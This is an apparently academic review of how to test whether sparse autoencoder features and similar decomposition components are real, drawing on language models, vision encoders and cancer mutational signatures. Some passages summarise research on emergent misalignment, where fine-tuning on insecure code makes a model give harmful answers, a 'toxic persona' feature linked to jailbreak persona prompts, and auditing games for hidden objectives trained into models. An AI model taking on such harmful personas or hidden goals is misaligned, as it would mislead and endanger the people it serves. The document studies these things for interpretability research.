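A change in the output is weak evidence by itself, because almost any direction can cause one. Suppose a word's score depends on the activation only through a direction w of length one, so that moving one unit along w raises the score by 1. In Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±1/48 with w, so moving 48 units along it typically raises or lowers the score by about 1. A researcher who keeps increasing α until the behaviour changes could therefore get a result from a meaningless direction.

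An effect can also come from a neighbouring feature. If a feature has a cosine of 0.5 with w, steering by 10 units along the feature adds 5 units along w. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove an upper bound on the resulting error for a simplified model. The bound grows with the squared cosines between features. They trained an SAE with a penalty on this overlap, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with the SAE in place. In one maths problem about a man called Mike, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624. Such clean edits are useful, but they don't show which variables the original model used, because the team had adapted the model to the SAE.

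### Controls for an effect

Four controls address the most obvious alternative explanations:

- Random directions, with the same length as the feature's contribution and the covariance of the data, show how much any disturbance of that size would do.
- Other features from the same dictionary, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, provide a stricter comparison.
- Shuffled matches give each feature another feature's partner, and test whether a claimed correspondence between two dictionaries matters.
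- Tests of unrelated behaviour show whether the intervention changed one thing or damaged the model generally.

The last control is not enough on its own, because an edit that does nothing also has no side effects. This helped the frozen dictionaries in the causal editing test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives an example of the second control, in an experiment that removed selected features while a model performed tasks based on examples in its prompt. On one task, removing 25 selected features reduced accuracy to 76.5%. In 20 trials that each removed 25 other features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On another task, accuracy was 95.7% after removing five selected features and averaged 98.3% after removing five control features, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The selected features clearly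 mattered more than the controls on both tasks, although on the second they accounted for only a small part of the model's performance. Because the experiment removed each group together, it doesn't show which individual features were responsible.

### Are single-word features necessary?

A feature that responds to only one word is convenient to test because the researcher knows which output to check. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied such features in six language models. For the ablation tests, they chose features whose directions were unusually close to one token's embedding. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in that token's logit, the score the model converts into a probability. The controls were other features from the same autoencoder whose average strength was within a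 factor of two of the tested feature's.

Cho and colleagues tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls, after correction for multiple tests. Part of this effect could come from how the features were selected. Gemma and GPT-2 use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so removing a direction close to a token's embedding may lower that token's score almost automatically. When Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with controls that were equally close to an embedding, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

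"Necessary" is still a strong word for the result. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, removing a Gemma Scope feature lowered the token's logit by 0.26 on average, which would reduce the token's odds by 23% if the other logits stayed the same. In the first quarter of the layers, the drop was 0.02, or about 2% of the odds. Across the whole sample, only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers.

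The choice of output also limits what the test can detect. A feature for "cat" may be active when the model reads "cat", but the logits at that position are for the next word. So the test measures whether the model becomes less likely to repeat "cat", not whether it still represents the sentence as being about a cat. Cho and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring changes in later layers. Removing features from early layers disturbed later layers the most, while removing them from late layers had the largest effect on the output.

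Cho and colleagues also report large differences between families of SAEs. After ablation, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features in Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama models, but for only 62–71% of those in Gemma Scope on the Gemma-2 models. They interpret a stable rank as a sign that other features carry the same information, but it could also mean that the removed feature had little effect. The two collections were also tested on different language models, so the SAEs may not account for the whole gap.

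Comparisons within the same model are more informative. Across 627 pairs of features for the same word in two Gemma models, features from BatchTopK SAEs affected later layers more than features from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. In a smaller comparison that changed only the activation rule, JumpReLU did better than TopK. The activation rule alone therefore doesn't explain the first result, and a researcher who switches to another SAE should repeat the ablation test.

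### The same ablation in another seed

Stability tests usually compare the directions of two features, but features with similar directions may be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) instead compared the effects of removing the features. The experiment used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert an image into a vector for each small patch. It didn't include a language model.

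Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. The Hungarian algorithm matched every sampled feature with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the first feature, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Removing the matched feature instead gave a second change, δ′. The output error is

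ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over 500 images that Li hadn't used to train the SAEs. The ablation "carries across seeds" if ε is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large just passes, with an error of exactly 0.25. A change of equal size passes only if its cosine with the first is at least 0.875. If the second ablation does nothing, the error is 1.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs | Share of strong matches |
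|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 | 70% | 89% |

A strong match here has encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, a threshold much like the strict rule in the stability tests. No weaker match passed in these settings, so the usual rule missed no pairs that passed. However, between 11% and 41% of the pairs it accepted had noticeably different effects. Only 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 sampled features in the three settings passed in all four other SAEs.

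In the controls, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random, untrained directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. One of 5,120 pairs passed when the SAEs were trained on Gaussian data.

These controls show that chance agreement is negligible, but they are easy to beat. At the edited layer, the same kind of error can be calculated directly from what the two features contribute:

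layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' strengths across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so it can't fall to 0.25 unless cρ is at least 0.87. A random direction in these encoders would rarely have a cosine above 0.2 with its partner, so it would have almost no chance of passing.

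The layer error also explains why pairs with similar directions can fail. If c is 0.9, ρ is 0.95 and r is 1, the error is 0.29, even though both cosines are high. Li found that this error predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The full test detected some differences that the layer error missed. One pair had a layer error of only 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

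Li tried combinations of up to eight features and weighted sums of the whole dictionary, but these raised the number of passes only slightly. In the third setting, for example, passes rose from 1,790 to at most 1,852. If one feature were often split into several in the other SAE, combining those parts should have made many of the failed pairs pass.

The pass rate also depended heavily on the setting. The layer-6 SAEs had an average of 552 active features per patch, compared with 76 in the third setting, and their edits went through more later layers. Li's results don't separate the effects of these two differences. A pass also doesn't establish the use claim, because two features that contribute nearly the same vectors will usually have the same effect when removed, whether or not the encoder treats that contribution as a unit.

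### Changing a model's training data

A researcher could repeat the gene and chemical experiments on a language model by changing its training data and checking whether a feature appears. Research on emergent misalignment comes close to this by showing that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for features involved in this change. The researchers trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, compared feature activity before and after fine-tuning, and steered the original model with candidate features. In pretraining text, the feature that most effectively steered the model towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responded to prompts meant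 to bypass the model's safeguards by giving it a different persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

This work combines both kinds of intervention, since fine-tuning changed the feature's activity and steering with the feature changed the model's behaviour. However, the feature was already in the dictionary before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that an existing feature became more active, not that a new one appeared. The feature supposedly represents quotations from villains, but the training examples weren't such quotations. Its activity could have risen as an indirect result of fine-tuning, just as signature 17 may be an indirect result of treatment with 5-fluorouracil.

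*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control, similar to the solvent treatment, to cancel changes caused by the subject matter. If training on harmful medical advice raised a feature's average activity by 0.9 and training on sound medical advice raised it by 0.6, only the remaining 0.3 would be specific to the harmful advice. After this kind of comparison, the study shortlists the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject area. The researchers then make the final selection by hand, favouring features whose descriptions mention things like harmful content, deception or jailbreaks. Because the descriptions helped determine which features were kept, they can't serve as independent evidence that misalignment involves such features.

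A more direct test of the toxic persona feature would train new models on text without quotations from toxic characters. The comparison models would lose an equal amount of unrelated text. Each model would need a newly trained SAE, since a shared dictionary could impose the old feature on it. The experiment would also need several runs, because features sometimes disappear when only the seed changes. If a feature normally appears in 75% of runs, its absence from one altered model is weak evidence, because that would happen by chance 25% of the time. The probability that five independent models would all lack it by chance is about 0.001 (0.25⁵).

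Pretraining even small models this many times takes a lot of compute, and removing every trace of a concept from the text is difficult. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it mostly tests how training changes the model's use of features it already has.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. Following Judea Pearl, it separates three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case.

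If a classifier can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a harmful request, the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations produces more refusals, that change can affect refusal on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the same change will work against a new kind of attack. A steering direction may also combine several concepts, or cause refusals by a route that the model doesn't normally take.

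Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how a reader interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal, so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that necessity is a question of the third kind, which ordinary intervention experiments can't settle. This seems too pessimistic for ablation, because an AI researcher can rerun the same prompt with one feature removed and everything else at the start identical, whereas a biologist can't put a cell through the same month twice. The rerun shows exactly what that ablation would have done on that prompt. They are right, though, that the researcher must still specify what stays fixed. For example, a later layer may be able to recover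 the missing information from another word in the prompt. If that layer is recomputed after the ablation, the output may not change. If the researcher holds the layer at its original values, except for the direct effect of the missing feature, the output may change a great deal. Both results are correct, but they test different senses in which the feature could be necessary.

Joshi and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic view, which judges a method by whether it helps with a useful task. A developer who only wants fewer harmful answers can accept a steering direction that works reliably and does better than simpler methods, without deciding whether it is a genuine feature. The use claim requires more evidence, because even a specific and repeatable effect doesn't show that a feature is a single variable. In the absorption example, removing the "short" feature had a strong effect, even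 though the feature combined the word's identity with its first letter.

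## Predicting new data and outcomes

A decomposition usually describes the data it came from fairly well because the algorithm fitted it to that data. There is more reason to trust a component if it also predicts something not used in the fitting. The easiest target is more data of the same kind. A harder target is an outcome measured separately, such as whether a drug kills a tumour's cells. The hardest is something nobody had thought to look for, such as errors in a dataset that everyone assumed was clean.

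### Reconstructing held-out data

To test reconstruction fairly, the analyst fits the dictionary to part of the data, freezes it, and measures explained variance on the rest. This detects memorisation. For example, a dictionary with one direction for each of 1,000 training vectors would reconstruct them all perfectly, with one active feature each, but would reconstruct the next 1,000 poorly.

It doesn't catch much else. For any invertible matrix B,

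x = As = (AB)(B⁻¹s)

so the columns of AB reconstruct new recordings exactly as well as the true mixing matrix does. In an SAE, the limit on active features rules out most choices of B, but good reconstruction can still hide wrong directions, as it did in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Held-out reconstruction therefore supports the data claim for a dictionary as a whole, but hardly at all for one component.

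### Drug response in cancer cell lines

*Mutational signatures are markers of drug sensitivity of cancer cells* (Levatić, Salvadores and colleagues, 2022) reports a large test of whether the mutational signatures in a cell line predict an outside outcome, the amount of a drug needed to harm the cells. Cell lines rarely come with healthy tissue from the same person, which would help identify the inherited variants that greatly outnumber the tumour's own mutations. The team grouped each cell line with people of similar ancestry and subtracted that group's typical pattern. On tumours with a known answer, this cut the error in the mutation pattern from 124.1 with ordinary filtering to 68.8, close to the 67.5 expected from random sampling alone. NMF on 1,071 cell lines then gave 52 signatures that resembled known ones and five that didn't.

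The prediction test used 930 cell lines from 29 cancer types and 518 drugs. For each cancer type, the team trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and tested them on cell lines left out of training. The competing predictors were mutations in 470 cancer genes, copy-number changes (extra or missing stretches of DNA) at 425 genes, and DNA methylation, a chemical mark that can silence genes, at 378 genes. Signatures had the best average rank, 3.75, compared with 4.20 to 4.49 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

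The signatures' lead looks smaller when counted by cancer type. They had a lower average error than methylation in 13 of 16 types, but beat gene mutations and copy-number changes in only 10 each. A fair coin gives 10 or more heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The ranking draws on far more comparisons, but many involve the same cell lines, so they aren't independent.

Gene expression, measured as the activity of 1,564 genes, was also a very good predictor, but signatures still added information. For 891 combinations of drug and cancer type, a model using signatures beat one that always predicts the average response, while a model using expression did not. A model using gene mutations beat the average where expression did not for 563 combinations. With about 32 cell lines per cancer type, even a worthless predictor will sometimes beat the average, so comparing 891 with 563 is more informative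 than either number alone.

Levatić and colleagues then looked for individual associations that also held in a second measurement. These are the numbers that passed, with an estimated false discovery rate below 15%:

| Second measurement | Signatures | Gene mutations | Copy-number changes | Methylation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same drug in another screen | 290 | 37 | 55 | 64 |
| Another drug with the same target | 971 | 206 | 288 | 762 |
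| Disabling the gene that the drug targets | 130 | 123 | 100 | 86 |

The large advantage in the first row almost disappears in the third. All three checks also reuse many of the same cell lines. They guard against errors in the drug measurements, but not against a signature that happens to mark an unusual group of cell lines.

The team tried several ways of extracting the signatures and chose among them partly by how well the results predicted drug response, so drug response was not an entirely independent test of the method. Two earlier sets of signatures for the same cell lines, extracted without the ancestry correction, predicted worse than all three competitors. Comparing the 57 signatures with 57 arbitrary combinations of the same mutation counts would help show whether the decomposition itself improves prediction. If the arbitrary combinations predicted equally well, the mutations would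 be useful for choosing drugs but the signatures would have added nothing.

### Detecting faulty DNA repair

MMRDetect is a classifier for tumours that have lost mismatch repair, the system that corrects copying errors in DNA. Such tumours may respond to particular immunotherapies. Rogers (2021) explains in *Using CRISPR to understand how cancer mutations happen* that the classifier grew out of an experiment that disabled repair genes in stem cells. It uses measures such as how similar a tumour's insertions and deletions are to those of the edited cells.

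MMRDetect's developers trained it on 336 colorectal cancers, 79 of which had abnormal staining for repair proteins. The classifier agreed with the staining, which served as its reference label, on 330 of the 336 (98.2%). This is an optimistic estimate of its accuracy on new tumours because it comes from the training tumours. However, the developers checked the six disagreements using another program and a search for mutations in the repair genes, and concluded that the staining was wrong in all six.

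The other program, MSIseq, is also the simpler predictor to beat. It relies on how many mutations a tumour has, and not on their resemblance to a knockout. On 7,359 further cancers, the two methods compare as follows:

| | MSIseq: deficient | MSIseq: not deficient |
|---|---|---|
| MMRDetect: deficient | 587 | 34 |
| MMRDetect: not deficient | 20 | 6,718 |

The signature-based classifier and mutation counting agree on 99.3% of tumours, so any advantage of the signatures lies in the remaining 54. The developers argue that counting mutations misses repair-deficient tumours that have few mutations and wrongly flags other tumours that have many. That is plausible, but proving it requires an independent measurement of repair in those 54 tumours. Rogers adds that the classifier needs more testing outside colorectal cancer.

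The knockouts also predicted the pattern of mutations in patients' cells. Disabling the repair gene PMS2 left a different pattern from disabling MSH6, and cells from four patients with inherited defects, two in each gene, showed the same difference. The sample is small, but a count of mutations alone would not have predicted which pattern each patient's cells would have.

Predicting a treatment's success is harder than detecting a fault. The review *Portrait of a cancer* cites a study of pancreatic cancer in which every patient who responded to platinum chemotherapy had signature 3, which is associated with faults in the BRCA genes. This doesn't show how likely a patient with the signature is to respond, because many patients with the signature might not have responded. According to the review, HRDetect, a classifier for this kind of fault, still needs trials before doctors use it to select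 patients across all cancer types.

### SAE features against plain probes

For language models, the outside outcome to predict is usually a label on a text, and the simple baseline is a linear probe. A probe gives each text the score w · x + b, where x is an activation vector and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. An SAE probe replaces x with the strengths of a few SAE features. If those features are the concepts the model uses, they should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable.

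Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a set of ordinary methods improves prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and scored it on separate test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. Comparing the two scores measures what a researcher would gain from having SAEs available, and choosing on validation data keeps the test scores from influencing the choice.

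With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected in validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes, and they did no better than logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong. Overall, they performed best on 2.2% of datasets.

Probes built on the recovered features seemed to do much better when Kantamneni and colleagues let them use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probe still saw only the last token. Their share of wins rose to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods included a probe that could also use every token. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from access to more of the text.

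A feature for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A researcher would have been wrong to call it the model's concept of a living room, even though it predicted well on new English text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar results in 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts.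 Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others. Newer designs may not perform much better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that could easily be noise. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that work, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor predictor of performance on probing tasks.

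### AxBench and its critics

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. Most of the competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

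| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its written description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
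| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Access to labelled examples raised SAE detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the deficit came from choosing the wrong feature. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that the test texts often contained words that identified the concept. The methods ranked differently on steering, where the linear probe did worse than the described SAE feature despite detecting concepts far better.

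The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of the SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to be about single words and miss broader themes, and that this partly explains the poor results.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that weakness. They labelled features using tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

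This shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen features can do. The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen would need to train LoRA on the Stack Exchange concepts to compare the methods directly.

The features steered almost as well when the researchers chose them only by how well their activity matched the tags, without checking their effect on the output. In this setting, then, how well a feature predicted a human label was a reasonable guide to its causal effect, although the experiment by Mueller and colleagues described earlier found large side effects.

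### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply differently in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept the negative results but limit their scope, pointing out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept in advance. An SAE loses some information when it computes its code from the activation, so it is no surprise that a probe with direct access to the activation does better. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody has asked about.

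To find out what makes people click on headlines, for instance, a researcher can compute the SAE features of each headline, see which ones predict clicks, and read their descriptions. SAEs trained on headlines have features for protests, practical instructions and cats. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite this kind of hypothesis generation as a success, along with work that traces the concepts a model uses when it adds numbers or completes a poem. The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is still thin and comes mainly from two lines of work, one of them by members of the same team. A fair test would also use competing methods to suggest concepts, for example by grouping similar headlines or asking a language model for ideas.

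Searches for errors in datasets have provided some tests of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical but labelled "grammatical". The votes of three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels in 25% of cases. In an earlier check, human speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the true share of errors is uncertain, but the dataset does contain them.

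This is a good example of the hardest kind of prediction because nobody had set out to find these errors. However, the team later found that an ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences. The single feature was more accurate than the probe on those sentences and about equally accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the rest.

The same thing happened with a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in one. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues found with SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as closing brackets, but thought they could probably have found this without SAEs, given more time. SAEs are useful here because their features often already have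 descriptions and can reveal several problems separately, whereas a probe mixes them into one direction.

Simple methods have also done well in audits of models. In an auditing game, investigators search for a hidden objective that colleagues have trained into a model. SAE features can help with the search, but in one game semantic search, which retrieves text by its meaning, was a good alternative. In another experiment, researchers removed SAE features to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions, and deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

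Unlike in an auditing game, an auditor examining a new model has no known answer to compare against. An active "deception" feature is therefore a lead to follow up, for example by checking whether the model's statements contradict information it was given. If following up the feature repeatedly uncovers problems that other searches of equal effort miss, that is evidence that the feature is useful. An impressive example chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence, because it leaves out the leads that came to nothing.

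### Why useful components need not be real

Arbitrary coordinates can predict very well. Suppose an alarm next to the first microphone in the two-speaker room goes off when the sound there, 2s₁ + 3s₂, exceeds a threshold. The raw recording x₁ is that sum, so it predicts the alarm perfectly. If the voices are independent and have equal variance, the first voice has a correlation of only 0.55 with the sum, and the second has a correlation of 0.83. An analyst who ranked single components by how well they predict the alarm would therefore prefer the unseparated mixture to either true source.

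If the predictor can use all the coordinates at once, the choice of coordinates may not matter at all. For any invertible matrix B,

w · x = (B⁻ᵀw) · (Bx)

where B⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of B. Every linear prediction from x is therefore also available from Bx, however arbitrary B is. A linear probe that uses every coordinate can show that the information is present, but it can't show that one set of axes is the right one. The axes only start to matter when the researcher restricts the predictor, for example to a few features or a few training examples.

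A real source can also fail to predict the chosen outcome. Cells without mismatch repair often can't survive losing the WRN gene. Levatić and colleagues found that, among the repair-related signatures in the cell lines, SBS6, SBS15 and SBS20 strongly predicted this weakness, but their version of SBS44 did not. They suggest that the signatures reflect different kinds of repair failure. This one outcome is not enough to conclude that SBS44 has no biological cause.

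The same reasoning limits what the probing results show about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true internal variables might give only a small advantage over an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues add that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case a good SAE would have no single feature for it. Both papers' results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as detectors on tasks like these, but weaker evidence that any particular feature is false.

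### Equal size and equal access

A prediction supports a component only if it beats a baseline of the same size with the same access to data. Both predictors must use the same number of coordinates, chosen from equally long lists. They must also use the same labelled examples and the same parts of each text, and be tuned with equal effort. In the experiments above, extra labels accounted for most of an SAE's deficit in AxBench, and extra tokens accounted for much of its apparent advantage in probing.

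Suppose a researcher has a probe that uses 16 features from a dictionary of 131,072. A suitable baseline would be 16 features picked with the same labels from a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. Comparing the probe with an ordinary one, trained on the full activations for the same examples, shows how much of the available information the features capture. If the trained features do better than the random ones but worse than the ordinary probe, the dictionary has still learned something related to the label. If they only match the random ones, their accuracy, however high, is no evidence that those 16 features are genuine. This second result is a real possibility, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries came within a few hundredths of trained ones on single-feature probing.

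## Reaching a verdict on a language model feature

An engineer separating two voices knows that any source is a person talking. With a language model feature, the analyst first has to decide what could count as the source. It could be a regularity of the text (the source claim) or a variable the network computes with (the use claim), or the feature could be nothing more than a compact description of the activations (the data claim). These claims don't exclude one another, and one dictionary may well contain features of each kind.

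### A regularity of the text

Texts about trees differ from texts about pavements whether or not a model is trained on them. A model that learns to predict text may come to represent such regularities, and a good dictionary would then include them. Zhou and Klindt give a theoretical reason to expect this, using a classifier whose internal representation has at least as many dimensions as its labels effectively depend on. Under their assumptions, the best possible classifier represents the hidden variables as a linear mixture, plus a remainder that doesn't affect its output. Learning to predict well can therefore be enough to produce the kind of mixture that dictionary methods assume.

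Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that actual dictionaries find these regularities. Their intuition comes from vocabulary. Imagine a speaker with very few words who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. One word for the pair would save effort, but to describe a tree in a field the speaker would need a second word to cancel the pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better. The formal version says that a nearly optimal dictionary with m features recovers the true feature i if

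pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which that feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The result also requires the right sparsity and features that don't always occur together. If it applies, common features should persist in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries that learned from other texts.

Peng and colleagues found both patterns in two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries from different text collections shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, had a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. This baseline is easy to beat because a small change in the data can rotate components of similar variance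 into one another. SAEs trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance would be a harder baseline.

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, their representations should converge across architectures. Peng and colleagues' results help quantify this general expectation. Their largest SAEs on the two models, with 131,072 features each, had about 11,000 features whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more, and 27,000 at 0.5 or more, so the convergence is real but partial. The objection that both models received similar text is weaker here, because the text is the proposed source.

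If the source is a regularity of the text, researchers can test for it with labels, prompt edits and changes to the training data. Recurrence and prediction provide indirect evidence. Ablation can't test for it, because the regularity exists even if the model ignores it. Joshi and colleagues describe such a case in BERT. Simple classifiers could read parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information these classifiers use had little effect on BERT's word predictions.

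### A variable the network computes with

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* includes use in its working definition of a feature, which describes a correspondence between something inside the model and an outside condition that the model relies on for a task. Causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks, provides a way to test for this use. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, picks a candidate for one of its variables inside the network, and checks whether changing the candidate has the effect the algorithm predicts.

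*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a one, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If a candidate represents the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 81.

The variable may occupy several dimensions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied blocks of coordinates that each represent one concept. They proved that edits to whole blocks keep their meaning under any invertible change of coordinates within each block, and under any reordering of the blocks, as long as the researcher tracks which block represents which concept. A change that mixes blocks breaks at least one possible interpretation of this kind.

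A small example shows why single coordinates are less safe. Suppose one network stores two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂. Another stores y₂ = x₂, along with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Setting x₁ to 0 in the first network corresponds to copying y₂ into y₁ in the second, so the matching edit depends on another variable. If the researcher treats each pair as a block and sets both values together, the matching edit simply sets both values in the other network.

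Zaghw and colleagues also tested this on synthetic data, with a reference autoencoder and ten others. Four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. Block edits transferred from the reference to these four had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. This is the best current argument for intervening on whole blocks. But the theorem assumes that the researcher already knows the blocks and the concepts, and nobody has shown how to find them reliably in a language model.

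The main objection to causal abstraction is that some translation between a network and an algorithm always exists if there are no limits on how researchers may translate activations into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves this, and its experiments found such translations even for networks that couldn't do the task.

Restricting the search to linear translations helps, but Sutter and colleagues show that it isn't enough. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no later layer reads it. The second controls the verb, which is singular when this coordinate is negative. Both subjects are singular, so their activations might be (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). We then choose the direction halfway between the axes, (1, 1)/√2, and give the "man" activation the value that the "woman" activation has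 along it. The "man" activation becomes (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The swap suggests that gender controls the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose one.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and found working examples in real models. One is a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that let them control the carry in addition. Removing it left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the untouched model and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. The drop is slightly larger than the variation among the random subspaces (0.13 points), but far too small for a variable that addition depends on. The team acknowledges that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal.

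The geometry provides another check. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also pushed the verb toward the correct form. For the parasites, the direction that separated the cases was perpendicular to the one that pushed the verb.

Sutter and colleagues only speculate that SAEs could have the same problem. An ordinary SAE is trained without using the model's output, so it has less opportunity to learn parasites than a search that rewards successful interventions. The risk returns when an analyst searches 100,000 features and keeps the one with the largest effect on the output.

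If the source is a variable in the network, researchers can ablate it, swap its value between inputs, and repeat the ablation in networks trained from other seeds. Matching the feature to a label can only help name the variable.

### A compact description

A feature might also be only a convenient way to summarise activations. Joshi and colleagues connect this position to constructive empiricism, the view in the philosophy of science that a good theory must get observable results right but need not describe hidden entities correctly. An analyst could then use a "deception" feature to predict and steer a model without claiming that the model has a concept of deception. Two different dictionaries could both be good, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same points. Neel Nanda and colleagues have defended the closely related pragmatic view mentioned earlier.

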